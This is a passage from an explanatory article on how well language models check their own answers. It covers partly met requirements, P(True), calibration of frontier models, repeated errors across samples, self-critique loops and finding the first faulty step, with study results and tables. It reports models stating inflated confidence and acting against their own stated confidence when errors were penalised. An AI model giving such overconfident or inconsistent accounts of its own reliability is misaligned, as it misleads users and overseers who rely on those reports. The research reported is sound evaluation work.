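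An answer can also meet each requirement on its own and still be wrong. Balepur and colleagues discuss a question about an author in which several clues refer to the same play. An author would pass each clue separately even if one play fit the first clue and a different play fit the next. The formula for "correct" therefore works only if the list of requirements includes the links between them, which in this case means requiring that a single play fit all the clues.

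### Partly met requirements

So far each requirement has been either met or not. Lee and colleagues also allowed the label "partial" for an answer that clearly meets a requirement in part but not in full. Their annotators gave this label to 33 of the 653 requirements. With three labels, m requirements have 3^m possible patterns, one of which is fully correct. An answer can therefore fall short of five requirements in 242 ways, compared with 31 when there are only two labels.

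A yes/no verdict needs a rule for requirements that are only partly met. In MCJudgeBench, 10% of the requirements fail if "partial" counts as met, and 15% fail if it doesn't. At those rates, the share of answers judged correct on a question with five independent requirements would drop from 59% to 44% under the stricter rule. Two checkers may disagree about an answer only because one is stricter, and nobody can tell this from their verdicts.

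A verdict also hides how far an answer missed. Vasileva's programs gave each requirement a score from 0 to 1 as well as a pass or fail. When the prompt asked for 50 words, a 48-word answer scored about 0.96 and failed. On one word-level requirement, the models scored 79% on average but passed only 28% of the time. Failing the 48-word answer is right if it is for a form that accepts exactly 50 words, but a person who wanted a short paragraph would accept 48 words, though not 480.

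When an answer can meet some requirements and fail others, a confidence of 0.6 also becomes ambiguous. It should mean a 60% chance that the answer is entirely correct, but a reader could take it to mean that the answer is 60% correct. For example, an answer that certainly meets three of five requirements and certainly fails the other two should get a confidence of 0.

Some systems report a share of that kind. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a search system that judges a candidate answer on each part of the question as supported, not found or contradicted, then averages the judgements into one score. The separate judgements distinguish a hotel whose website doesn't mention dogs from one that bans them, but the average alone doesn't. In the hotel example, even an exact count such as "four out of five" carries only 1.31 of the 2.34 bits, and it doesn't show which requirement failed.

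### When a single verdict is enough

A single verdict leaves nothing out when a question has only one requirement, such as the right number in an arithmetic problem.

A single verdict also loses little when the user already knows the weak point. If the hotel has a 60% chance of taking dogs and a 99% chance of meeting each of the other requirements, a correct verdict of "incorrect" means there is a 94% chance that it doesn't take dogs. In a programming test by Harada and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length in 97% of its programs when that was the only style rule, but in 2% when there were five others. Anyone who knew about this weak point would check the line length first. But users usually learn of such a weak point from earlier checks of each requirement.

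A user who only has to accept or reject an answer doesn't need to know why it failed. If a website lists hundreds of hotels, it is easier to drop a doubtful one than to investigate it. An overall score can also be enough for choosing among finished answers. Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. They let GPT-5.5 make five attempts at each task and had another model score them. Submitting the attempt with the highest overall score raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised it to 92.1%. The choice used only one number per attempt, although that number was computed from separate scores for three criteria.

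Rejecting an answer works less well if the replacement comes from the same model. If each new hotel had an independent 59% chance of being right, at least one of five would be right 99% of the time. Vasileva tested three models, generating five answers to each prompt and counting the prompt as a success if any answer met every requirement. The success rate rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected from independent attempts. The models tended to repeat the same failure, even though the wording of the five answers nearly always differed. A model told only that its answer is incorrect may well miss the same requirement when it tries again.

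A single verdict can also save work as a first test. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed screening American recruits for syphilis in a similar way, by mixing the blood of several men, testing the mixture, and testing the men one by one only if it was positive. With a perfect checker and the five hotel requirements, the overall verdict is "incorrect" 41% of the time. Running the five separate checks only in those cases takes 1 + 0.41 × 5 = 3.05 checks on average, compared with 5 for checking every requirement from the start. The saving disappears once the answers meet each requirement less than about 72% of the time, because the overall verdict is then "incorrect" so often that the separate checks are usually needed anyway.

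## How far can the single verdict be trusted?

Most of the hotel calculations assumed a perfect checker. Real checkers are much weaker, and their AUROC roughly indicates by how much. Suppose the confidence scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, with the cut-off halfway between them. A checker with an AUROC of 0.7 then flags about 64% of the wrong answers and passes about 64% of the right ones. The imperfect checker in the hotel example, with 75% for both, would have an AUROC of about 0.83, which is better than most of the results below. With an AUROC of 0.7, a flag raises the chance that the hotel refuses dogs from 10% to only about 14%.

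Most of these results come from questions with one right answer, so they don't settle how well models judge an answer that has to meet five requirements.

### P(True) compared with the probability of the answer

Self-evaluation requires a second pass through the model, but the first pass already gives the answer's probability. Phalod compared self-evaluation with this probability on five small models that anyone can download, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

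The models didn't write their answers. Software computed how probable each model found the text of each option, and took the option with the highest score as the answer. For an option with L tokens, the score was either the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities or their average:

sum = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_L)

average = sum / L

The confidence in the chosen option was exp(score) divided by the total of exp(score) over all the options.

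The sum and the average can favor different answers. In an invented example, option A has two tokens and a sum of −4, while option B has six tokens and a sum of −9. A wins on the sum with a confidence of 0.99, but B wins on the average (−1.5 against −2) with a confidence of 0.62.

Phalod then asked each model whether the answer with the best average was true, and read off P(True). The table gives the AUROC of all three confidence scores.

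| Model | ARC: average | ARC: P(True) | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

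On ARC-Challenge, P(True) clearly beat the average for three of the five models, most of all for Qwen-7B, where AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886. But the average was easy to beat there, because its AUROC was close to 0.5 (chance) for every model. On TruthfulQA, the sum beat P(True) for all five models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did worse with P(True) than with the average (0.494 against 0.614), and TinyLlama's P(True) AUROC of 0.363 means its wrong answers usually had a higher P(True) than its right ones.

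For someone who withholds doubtful answers, P(True) had less of an advantage over the sum than AUROC suggests. If Qwen-7B answers only the half of the ARC questions with the highest confidence, its error rate is 12% with P(True), 15% with the sum and 36% with the average. If it answers 80% of the questions, the sum does better, with an error rate of 24% against 27% for P(True). This can happen because the sum also chooses the answers, so the two error rates are for different sets of answers. On TruthfulQA, a user who tolerates 20% errors could let Qwen-7B answer 35% of the questions with the sum but only 1% with P(True).

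The wording of the check also mattered on TruthfulQA. Qwen-1.5B's AUROC was 0.620 when Phalod presented the task as an audit and 0.548 with the other wording. On ARC-Challenge, the AUROCs for the two wordings never differed by more than 0.026.

Two of the failures are weak evidence. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model got only 28% of the ARC questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The DeepSeek model also learned from a model that reasons at length, but in this test it had to give its verdict immediately, so the experiment can't show how well reasoning models check themselves when they have room to reason.

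### Small and large models

Qwen-7B was better at judging its own answers than Qwen-1.5B, and in 2022 larger models also had better P(True) estimates. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) found no such trend in five newer models, from Ministral-3-3B (about 3 billion parameters) to GPT-4.1. The models were tested on TruthfulQA, exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and medical entrance exam questions (MedMCQA).

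GPT-4.1 got 65% of its TruthfulQA answers right, against 36% for Ministral, and its P(True) also had the higher AUROC there (0.71 against 0.57). But Ministral's AUROC was higher on the exam questions (0.67 against 0.62), and the two were about level on the medical questions (0.65 and 0.64). Kapikiran and colleagues also tried eight other confidence scores. The most consistent improvement came from showing the model several of its own answers together with the option "None of the above", and counting the probability of that option against the chosen answer. This raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons.

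"Reasonably" fairly describes an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.71, but the result doesn't mean that small models are as good at recognizing their limits as large ones. A small model probably gets mainly the easy questions right, so much of its AUROC may come from separating easy questions from hard ones. A large model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

Purpose-built confidence estimators don't necessarily do better than a prompted verdict. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* collected 347,496 answers, with their reasoning, from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. It compared more than ten estimators, most of them small programs trained on a model's internal numbers or on the text of its reasoning. The best AUROC on new sets of questions, averaged over models and tests, was 0.672, for programs that used the text. The lowest calibration error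 was 0.148, from a different type of estimator. Another model, GPT-5-nano, graded the open-ended answers and made some errors, which tend to lower any estimator's AUROC.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Most of the recent figures for the strongest commercial models come from the confidence they state in their answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) reported results for models from six labs that had to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly all its answers at 90 or above. When the evidence was clean, 123 answers fell in that range, with an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. A rule that accepted every answer rated 90 or above would have passed about 21 wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. It was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident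 when the evidence was buried.

The newest models in these studies, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, were better calibrated on medical questions. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.074 for Sol with medium reasoning and 0.113 for Luna. Without reasoning, Sol had an AUROC of 0.78. Microsoft-Decision-1, also in the study, had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.81 but was very overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.331.

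Sol's AUROC has a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.91. Intervals this wide are common for strong models, which make too few errors for a precise estimate. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.919 on 108 questions, but got only about six wrong. The much smaller GPT-5-nano made about 31 errors and had an AUROC of 0.644. GPT-5.5 did so well that the test gave no AUROC for it.

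A more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and an open model with 32 billion parameters on the same 300 questions. Both worked as agents, taking several steps to reach an answer and stating their confidence along the way. Gemini was more accurate, but its calibration error was 0.248, compared with 0.125 for the open model.

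Models can be extremely overconfident on very hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a frontier model for the probability that it could settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine conjectures, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, or the 0.09 by answering 10%. The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80 to 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated at 50 to 59%. A mathematician could have used these estimates to choose which conjectures to try first, but not to judge whether a proof was correct.

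### Stated confidence and what the model then does

A user might hope that a model which states a low confidence would also decline to answer when an error is costly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is

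c − (1 − c) × λ

which is positive only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.91, and with a penalty of 100, only above 0.99.

The models answered almost every question even though the prompt stated the penalty for wrong answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain matched the rule for its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to base the decision on their confidence changed almost nothing.

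The stated confidences hardly changed with the penalty for errors, which is right because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. They were also badly calibrated. Even the best of the ten models had a calibration error of 0.47 on this test. But they were still informative enough that every model lost fewer points when Wang, Zhou and colleagues applied the rule to them outside the model. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. Software that withholds doubtful answers should therefore apply the cut-off itself instead of leaving the decision to the model. The study didn't include the largest models of its time, so newer ones may behave differently.

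### The answer and the check use the same knowledge

A model may get an answer wrong through a slip, such as a miscopied digit, or because it learned something false. Checking the answer can reveal a slip. But if the model learned the wrong year for a treaty, it will check its answer against that same year and judge it correct. That could explain why P(True) did worse on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, than on ARC-Challenge. Phalod suggests something similar, but warns that the two tests also differ in other ways.

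*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) looked for this effect inside four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Researchers have often been able to predict from hidden states whether an answer is right. If these states contained information about correctness that was separate from the model's own verdict, they could be used to find wrong answers that the model judges correct.

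To find out, Lu had each model answer every question eight times and kept the questions that got at least one right and one wrong answer. The model then had to say whether it believed each of two answers, one right and one wrong, to be correct. Lu kept only clear verdicts, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3, then subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. This gives a direction, and an answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it.

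Cases where the model's verdict is wrong show whether a score follows the truth or the verdict. In Lu's example, a model says that 14 × 14 is 197 (it is 196) and approves its answer with a probability of 0.86. A score that followed the truth would rank right answers the model had rejected above wrong answers it had approved. Lu computed the direction from maths questions and tested it on questions about films, and then did the reverse, for each of the four models. In all eight comparisons, the approved wrong answers scored higher, so the supposed truth signal followed the model's verdict.

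Lu selected these conflicts on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are. Much larger models may also behave differently. If shared faulty knowledge is the main cause of false passes, rewording the check or reading the hidden states in this way should do little to catch these errors. Looking the fact up should help a lot. Asking another model should help only if that model didn't learn the same falsehood.

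### The same wrong answer, again and again

Agreement among samples exposes an error only if the wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often they coincide. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly drawn wrong samples match is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summing over the different wrong answers

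If five samples are wrong, and four of them give 12 while one gives 15, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

Althoubi isolated the effect of reasoning by using two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can run with or without written reasoning. Each version answered each of 1,171 problems from five tests eight times. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. For the model with 32 billion parameters, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on mathematics problems with free-form answers, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on hard science questions with four options. Errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

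Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Voting among samples therefore still helped, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by agreement. In a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, which Althoubi cites, a detector based on variation among 15 samples had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied, but 0.46 on errors that every sample shared. Althoubi's models had at most 32 billion parameters. For a larger model, Althoubi cites Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on the same hard science questions even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The 48% is approximate because students ran those experiments without recording the exact version of the model.

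Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting each sample's vote by a confidence signal, in 280 combinations of method, model and test. None beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. In the few cases where the two votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time.

Training a model to predict its own success may not solve the problem either. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects they tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer would then predict success, and drawing more samples would not reveal the error.

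### Choosing among one's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested the intuition that recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. They used 14 models that are now obsolete, up to GPT-4-turbo. Each model wrote several answers to a question. The researchers scored one answer picked at random, then asked the model to choose the best one and scored its choice. If recognizing were easier than producing, the chosen answers should have been clearly better than the random ones.

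In more than fifty experiments on school maths, trivia, TruthfulQA and open-ended instructions, models' choices of answer were a statistically significant improvement on random picks only twice. GPT-4-turbo's choices were right 79.1% of the time on TruthfulQA, compared with 77.4% for random picks. On school maths, Llama-2-70B-Chat's choices were right 36.6% of the time, worse than the 42.5% for random picks. Neither more examples in the prompt nor written reasoning reliably helped.

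A model that can recognize right answers to some extent may still show only a small gain in this experiment. Suppose all the samples are right on 60% of questions, all are wrong on 20%, and half are right on the remaining 20%. A random pick is right 70% of the time, and even a perfect chooser reaches only 80%. A chooser that picks a right answer on 60% of the mixed questions gets 72%, a gain of two points over picking at random. The finding is therefore compatible with the modest AUROC values above.

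A further experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests why the models had difficulty. They replaced the wrong candidates with easier ones, such as the correct answer to a different trivia question, or a maths result multiplied or divided by 100. The models then chose much better on trivia and also improved on maths. So they could pick out a right answer among implausible ones, but had trouble telling it apart from their own more plausible errors.

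The same is true of newer models. In the tests by Kapikiran and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose among four of its own answers to each TruthfulQA question and was right 73.6% of the time. Taking the most probable of the four gave 71.9%, and on the medical questions the two methods differed by only 0.2 points. Showing a model alternative answers can also make it more confident. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B's average P(True) on questions with one correct answer was already far too high at 79%, and rose to 88% when the prompt included its other candidate answers.

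If a model rates its own errors as plausible, choosing among its answers should help most when the errors are careless and varied, and least when the model tends to give the same wrong answer.

### Judging one's own reasoning

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, compared how well models judge their own reasoning and other models' reasoning. They collected 1,236 long solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Human experts marked the faulty sections, and models then had to list them. All three models scored lower on their own reasoning than on the others' reasoning. The drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, at 36%.

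DeepSeek-R1 may have done worse on its own solutions because they contained fewer easy errors, rather than because it is especially bad at finding its own mistakes. He and colleagues found that most models detect mistakes in calculation more easily than any other common type. These made up 17.9% of the errors by QwQ-32B-Preview, but 3.1% of those by DeepSeek-R1. If this explains the result, other models would also struggle with DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

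A selection effect also puts a model checking its own answer at a disadvantage that another model doesn't have. These models check and revise their work as they write, so any error left in the final answer is one the model has already missed at least once.

### Does a model know anything special about itself?

A model with some insight into its own abilities should judge them more accurately than it judges those of other models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for such insight in 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer each of nearly 5,000 questions from six tests, and then had it answer them.

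For every pair of models, Moran and Whiting checked whether the one that was more confident on a given question also did better on it. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad-level mathematics. On all but one test, even this faint relation disappeared among models of similar accuracy. The models largely agreed on which questions looked hard, and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. According to Moran and Whiting, Claude's self-assessment describes Gemini's performance just as well as it describes Claude's.

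The exception was a set of mathematics problems, because models trained to reason often attempted a problem when asked whether they could solve it, then reported how the attempt had gone. Their confidence came from that attempt, which any capable model could have made.

Moran and Whiting asked a few models the same question about their abilities 20 times each and used the share of "yes" replies as a confidence score. In six of seven cases, the average score across all the models predicted a model's success better than that model's own score did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the average had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own score.

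These results are limited because the models judged whether they could answer a question, which is closer to P(IK) than to P(True). A model judging a finished answer has more information to use. Some evidence also points the other way. Moran and Whiting cite a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which models, after extra training, predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers did. But predicting one's own answer is different from judging whether it is true.

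A fair test needs at least two models that each judge both sets of answers. The AUROC values in this table are invented.

| | Answers by A | Answers by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by A | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Judged by B | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Model A does worse on its own answers than on B's, just as DeepSeek-R1 did on its own reasoning. But B also does worse on A's answers, so they are simply harder to judge. Comparing the two self-judgements with the two judgements of the other model removes this effect:

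(0.70 + 0.70) − (0.80 + 0.60) = 0

A positive result would mean that models have some special knowledge of their own answers, and a negative one that they are especially bad at spotting their own errors. Moran and Whiting's findings suggest the result will be near zero. The drop for DeepSeek-R1 suggests it will be negative, unless that drop only reflects the kinds of errors in the model's solutions.

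The best choice of checker depends on the sign of the result. If the result is negative, a second model of equal ability should check the answer. If it is positive, the model that wrote the answer should be among the checkers. If it is zero, who wrote the answer doesn't matter, and a user should choose the most capable checker or combine several models' verdicts. Combining verdicts would still fail on errors that all the models share.

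## Can a model say where its own answer goes wrong?

A user who gets the verdict "incorrect" usually wants to know what to fix. The user can ask the model for a self-critique, a written account of what is wrong with its answer. If the answer includes written reasoning, the user can also ask for the number of the first faulty step. A critique can point out a requirement the answer never addressed, which a step number often can't do.

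### A loop of critique and revision

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, criticize it and revise it. After the model answers the question, a second prompt gives it the question and its answer and asks for feedback. A third prompt adds the feedback and asks for a better answer. The software repeats the last two steps up to four times, keeping all earlier answers and feedback in the prompt, and stops early if the feedback indicates that nothing needs fixing.

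The model needs no extra training, but the prompts contain examples of good feedback. This feedback is specific, meaning it identifies the words to change, and actionable, meaning it proposes a change. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, good feedback would be that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2.

Madaan and colleagues compared this kind of feedback with generic feedback and with no feedback. They used GPT-3.5 for the acronym task and ChatGPT for the other two tasks. Scores are percentages.

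| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the opinion in a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on all three tasks, but its lead over generic feedback was large only for reviews. For programs, the generic feedback "Improve the efficiency of the code" did nearly as well, although it only repeats the task.

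The loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but by at most 0.2 points on school maths problems. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its maths solutions was that everything looked good. About a quarter of all its maths solutions were wrong, so it must have passed at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than 5 points.

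The task most like a question with several requirements was to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts. The average score across three models rose from 29.0 to 49.7 in three rounds. Madaan and colleagues suggest that the loop helps with this task because a first attempt has so many chances to miss a concept.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found another reason: the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they reran the experiment with the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and the feedback loop lowered this to 75.1. Stating the requirements clearly at the start therefore worked better than six further calls to the model. This result doesn't rule out a different method, in which the loop checks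 an answer against an explicit list of requirements.

A revision can also repair one part of an answer and damage another. Madaan and colleagues saw this with acronyms, which need several qualities at once, so they had the model score each quality separately and used the scores to choose among the versions.

### Revision without outside feedback

Huang and colleagues also tested self-correction on questions with one right answer. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, without being told whether it had been right. In a second version, software checked each answer against the right one and stopped the process as soon as they matched. The table shows accuracy in percent.

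| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Software stops at a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Earlier papers had reported gains using the method in the last column. That method can only raise accuracy, because the software never lets the model change a right answer, so even random revisions would help. When the model could also change right answers, accuracy fell in every row.

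On school maths, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about 75% of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The common-sense questions were multiple-choice, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a request to look for problems pushed the model towards another plausible option. The wording of the request also mattered. After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on school maths fell from 91.5% to 90.0% when it was asked to report serious problems, but only to 91.0% when it was asked for a check and an explanation.

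Whether revision pays depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose it first gets a share A of the answers right, and that revision fixes a share f of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

A × (1 − b) + (1 − A) × f

which is an improvement only if A is below f/(f + b). A model that starts at 95.5%, like GPT-4 on school maths, could fix half its errors and still lose accuracy if it broke more than 2.4% of its right answers. As models improve, they can afford fewer and fewer false alarms.

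Models may be better at catching errors while they are still writing. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. Open-weight models, including those without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the error later in the same reply, sometimes without mentioning it. But an inserted error may be easier for a model to notice than one it found plausible enough to write itself.

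### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

A critique may leave out a flaw even when the model's yes/no verdict reflects it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained each model to summarize one aspect of a text, say whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques. In one example, the question was about a story's setting, and the answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, Minecraft.

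Saunders and colleagues turned the yes/no judgement into a score, much as P(True) does, and compared how well this score and the critiques distinguished good answers from poor ones. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize. But the researchers found no clear sign that the critiques' disadvantage relative to the yes/no score shrank as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't put into critiques.

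A yes/no score could also reflect a general impression of quality, in which case the model would have no particular flaw to describe. Either way, replacing the verdict with a critique can lose information about whether the answer is wrong, so it makes sense to ask for both.

Later models showed a similar gap when they called outside programs, or tools. In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the last call contained an error and, if so, what kind, such as a nonexistent tool or a wrong value. Claude 3.5 scored 81.6% on noticing errors but 55.7% on naming the kind. GPT-4o scored 78.7% and 69.7%. Claude 3.5 still chose the right tool 84.9% of the time when it had to correct the call, so a model can often repair an error that it can't classify. GPT-4o simulated many of the errors, so this was only partly a test of self-critique.

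### Finding the first faulty step

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, working out an order from clues, arithmetic, and completing sequences of brackets.

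In one solution, PaLM 2 has to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. In its fourth step, it correctly places "phone" before "ponderosa" but leaves "hypochlorite" out of the combined order. Non-experts marked the first mistake in the solutions to four kinds of puzzle, and they agreed almost perfectly (at least 0.979, where 1 is complete agreement). A program marked most of the bracket puzzles.

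Tyen and colleagues asked five models for the first mistake in three ways:

- The model saw the whole solution and gave a step number, or "No" if it found no mistake.
- The model judged each step with a yes or no, seeing the solution only up to that step.
- The model did the same, but reasoned in writing before each yes or no.

With the last two methods, the first step that got a "No" counted as the location of the error. GPT-4 did best, judging 52.9% of solutions correctly when it gave a plain yes or no for each step. It scored 39.8% when it saw the whole solution at once and 43.4% when it reasoned about each step. GPT-3.5 never scored above 15%.

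GPT-4's results look different when solutions with and without a mistake are separated. The table shows the percentage of solutions without a mistake that GPT-4 judged correct, and the percentage of solutions with a mistake in which it identified the step with the mistake.

| Puzzle (average steps) | Flawless: whole solution | Flawless: each step | Flawless: each step, with reasoning | Faulty: whole solution | Faulty: each step | Faulty: each step, with reasoning |
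|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (5.0) | 53 | 47 | 27 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| Swapped objects (5.4) | 83 | 83 | 80 | 59 | 63 | 92 |
| Word sorting (11.7) | 88 | 82 | 59 | 28 | 39 | 31 |
| Brackets (24.5) | 98 | 79 | 14 | 7 | 41 | 44 |

Order puzzles are missing from the table because only six of their solutions were flawless.

More checking produced more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every call to the model has some chance of reporting a mistake, so the chance of at least one report grows with the number of calls. If each check wrongly rejects a good step with probability e, a flawless solution with n steps passes every check with probability (1 − e)^n. For the bracket puzzles, the pass rates of 79% without reasoning and 14% with it correspond to an e of about 1% and 8% respectively, assuming independent checks and solutions of average length (24 steps).

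The overall scores partly hide this, because 85% of the sampled solutions had wrong final answers. A method that often reports errors will score well on this sample.

Looking for a mistake was also a poor way to judge the final answer. Calling every answer wrong gave an average F1 of 78. GPT-4, given whole solutions, beat that on only two of the five kinds of puzzle.

These models are now old, and most were judging another model's work. PaLM 2, which wrote the solutions, correctly located the error in at most 25% of them.

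A model might fail to find a mistake because it doesn't know the right solution. To test this, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models the reference solution along with the faulty one. They used 1,002 students' wrong solutions to school maths problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder problems. Without the reference solution, the best model identified the first faulty step in 54.9% of the school problems and 42.5% of the harder ones. With it, the figures were 64.1% and 49.7%. Guessing would have given 18.3% and 9.5%.

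So a lack of knowledge explains only part of the difficulty. A model's ability to solve a problem hardly predicted whether it would find the student's mistake. Part of the difficulty was that the reference solution could take a different approach from the student's. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model rewrite the reference solution to follow the student's approach, which raised Llama 3.1-405B's score on the harder problems from 39.5% to 47.9%.

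The same step misled Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialized in maths. In one rewrite, it kept the student's mistake and then made contradictory deductions to reach the known answer. Yet it had solved the problem correctly on its own, including the step where the student went wrong.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

Srivatsa and colleagues also found that models tended to place misunderstandings of the question later than they occurred, whereas they misplaced calculation slips about equally in both directions. This matters for questions with several requirements, because a model that misreads one may reason correctly from then on.

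Suppose a bus carries 30 passengers, with four times as many adults as children. Step 1 of a solution is that one passenger in four is a child, and step 2 is that there are therefore 30/4 = 7.5 children. The error is in step 1, because one passenger in five is a child. Step 2 looks absurd, but it follows correctly from step 1.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, developed a method for tracing such errors to their origin. For each step, a model judges whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether the next step can properly build on it. If the step follows but the next one can't properly build on it, the model splits that part of the solution into smaller units and checks again. It then lists up to five possible origins of the error, rewrites each one, and tests whether the inconsistency disappears. In the bus example,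 changing "one in four" to "one in five" would remove the half child.

The table compares this method with a single check of the whole solution. All figures are percentages. The maths solutions are for school problems, and the researchers made the medical ones by planting errors in existing reasoning.

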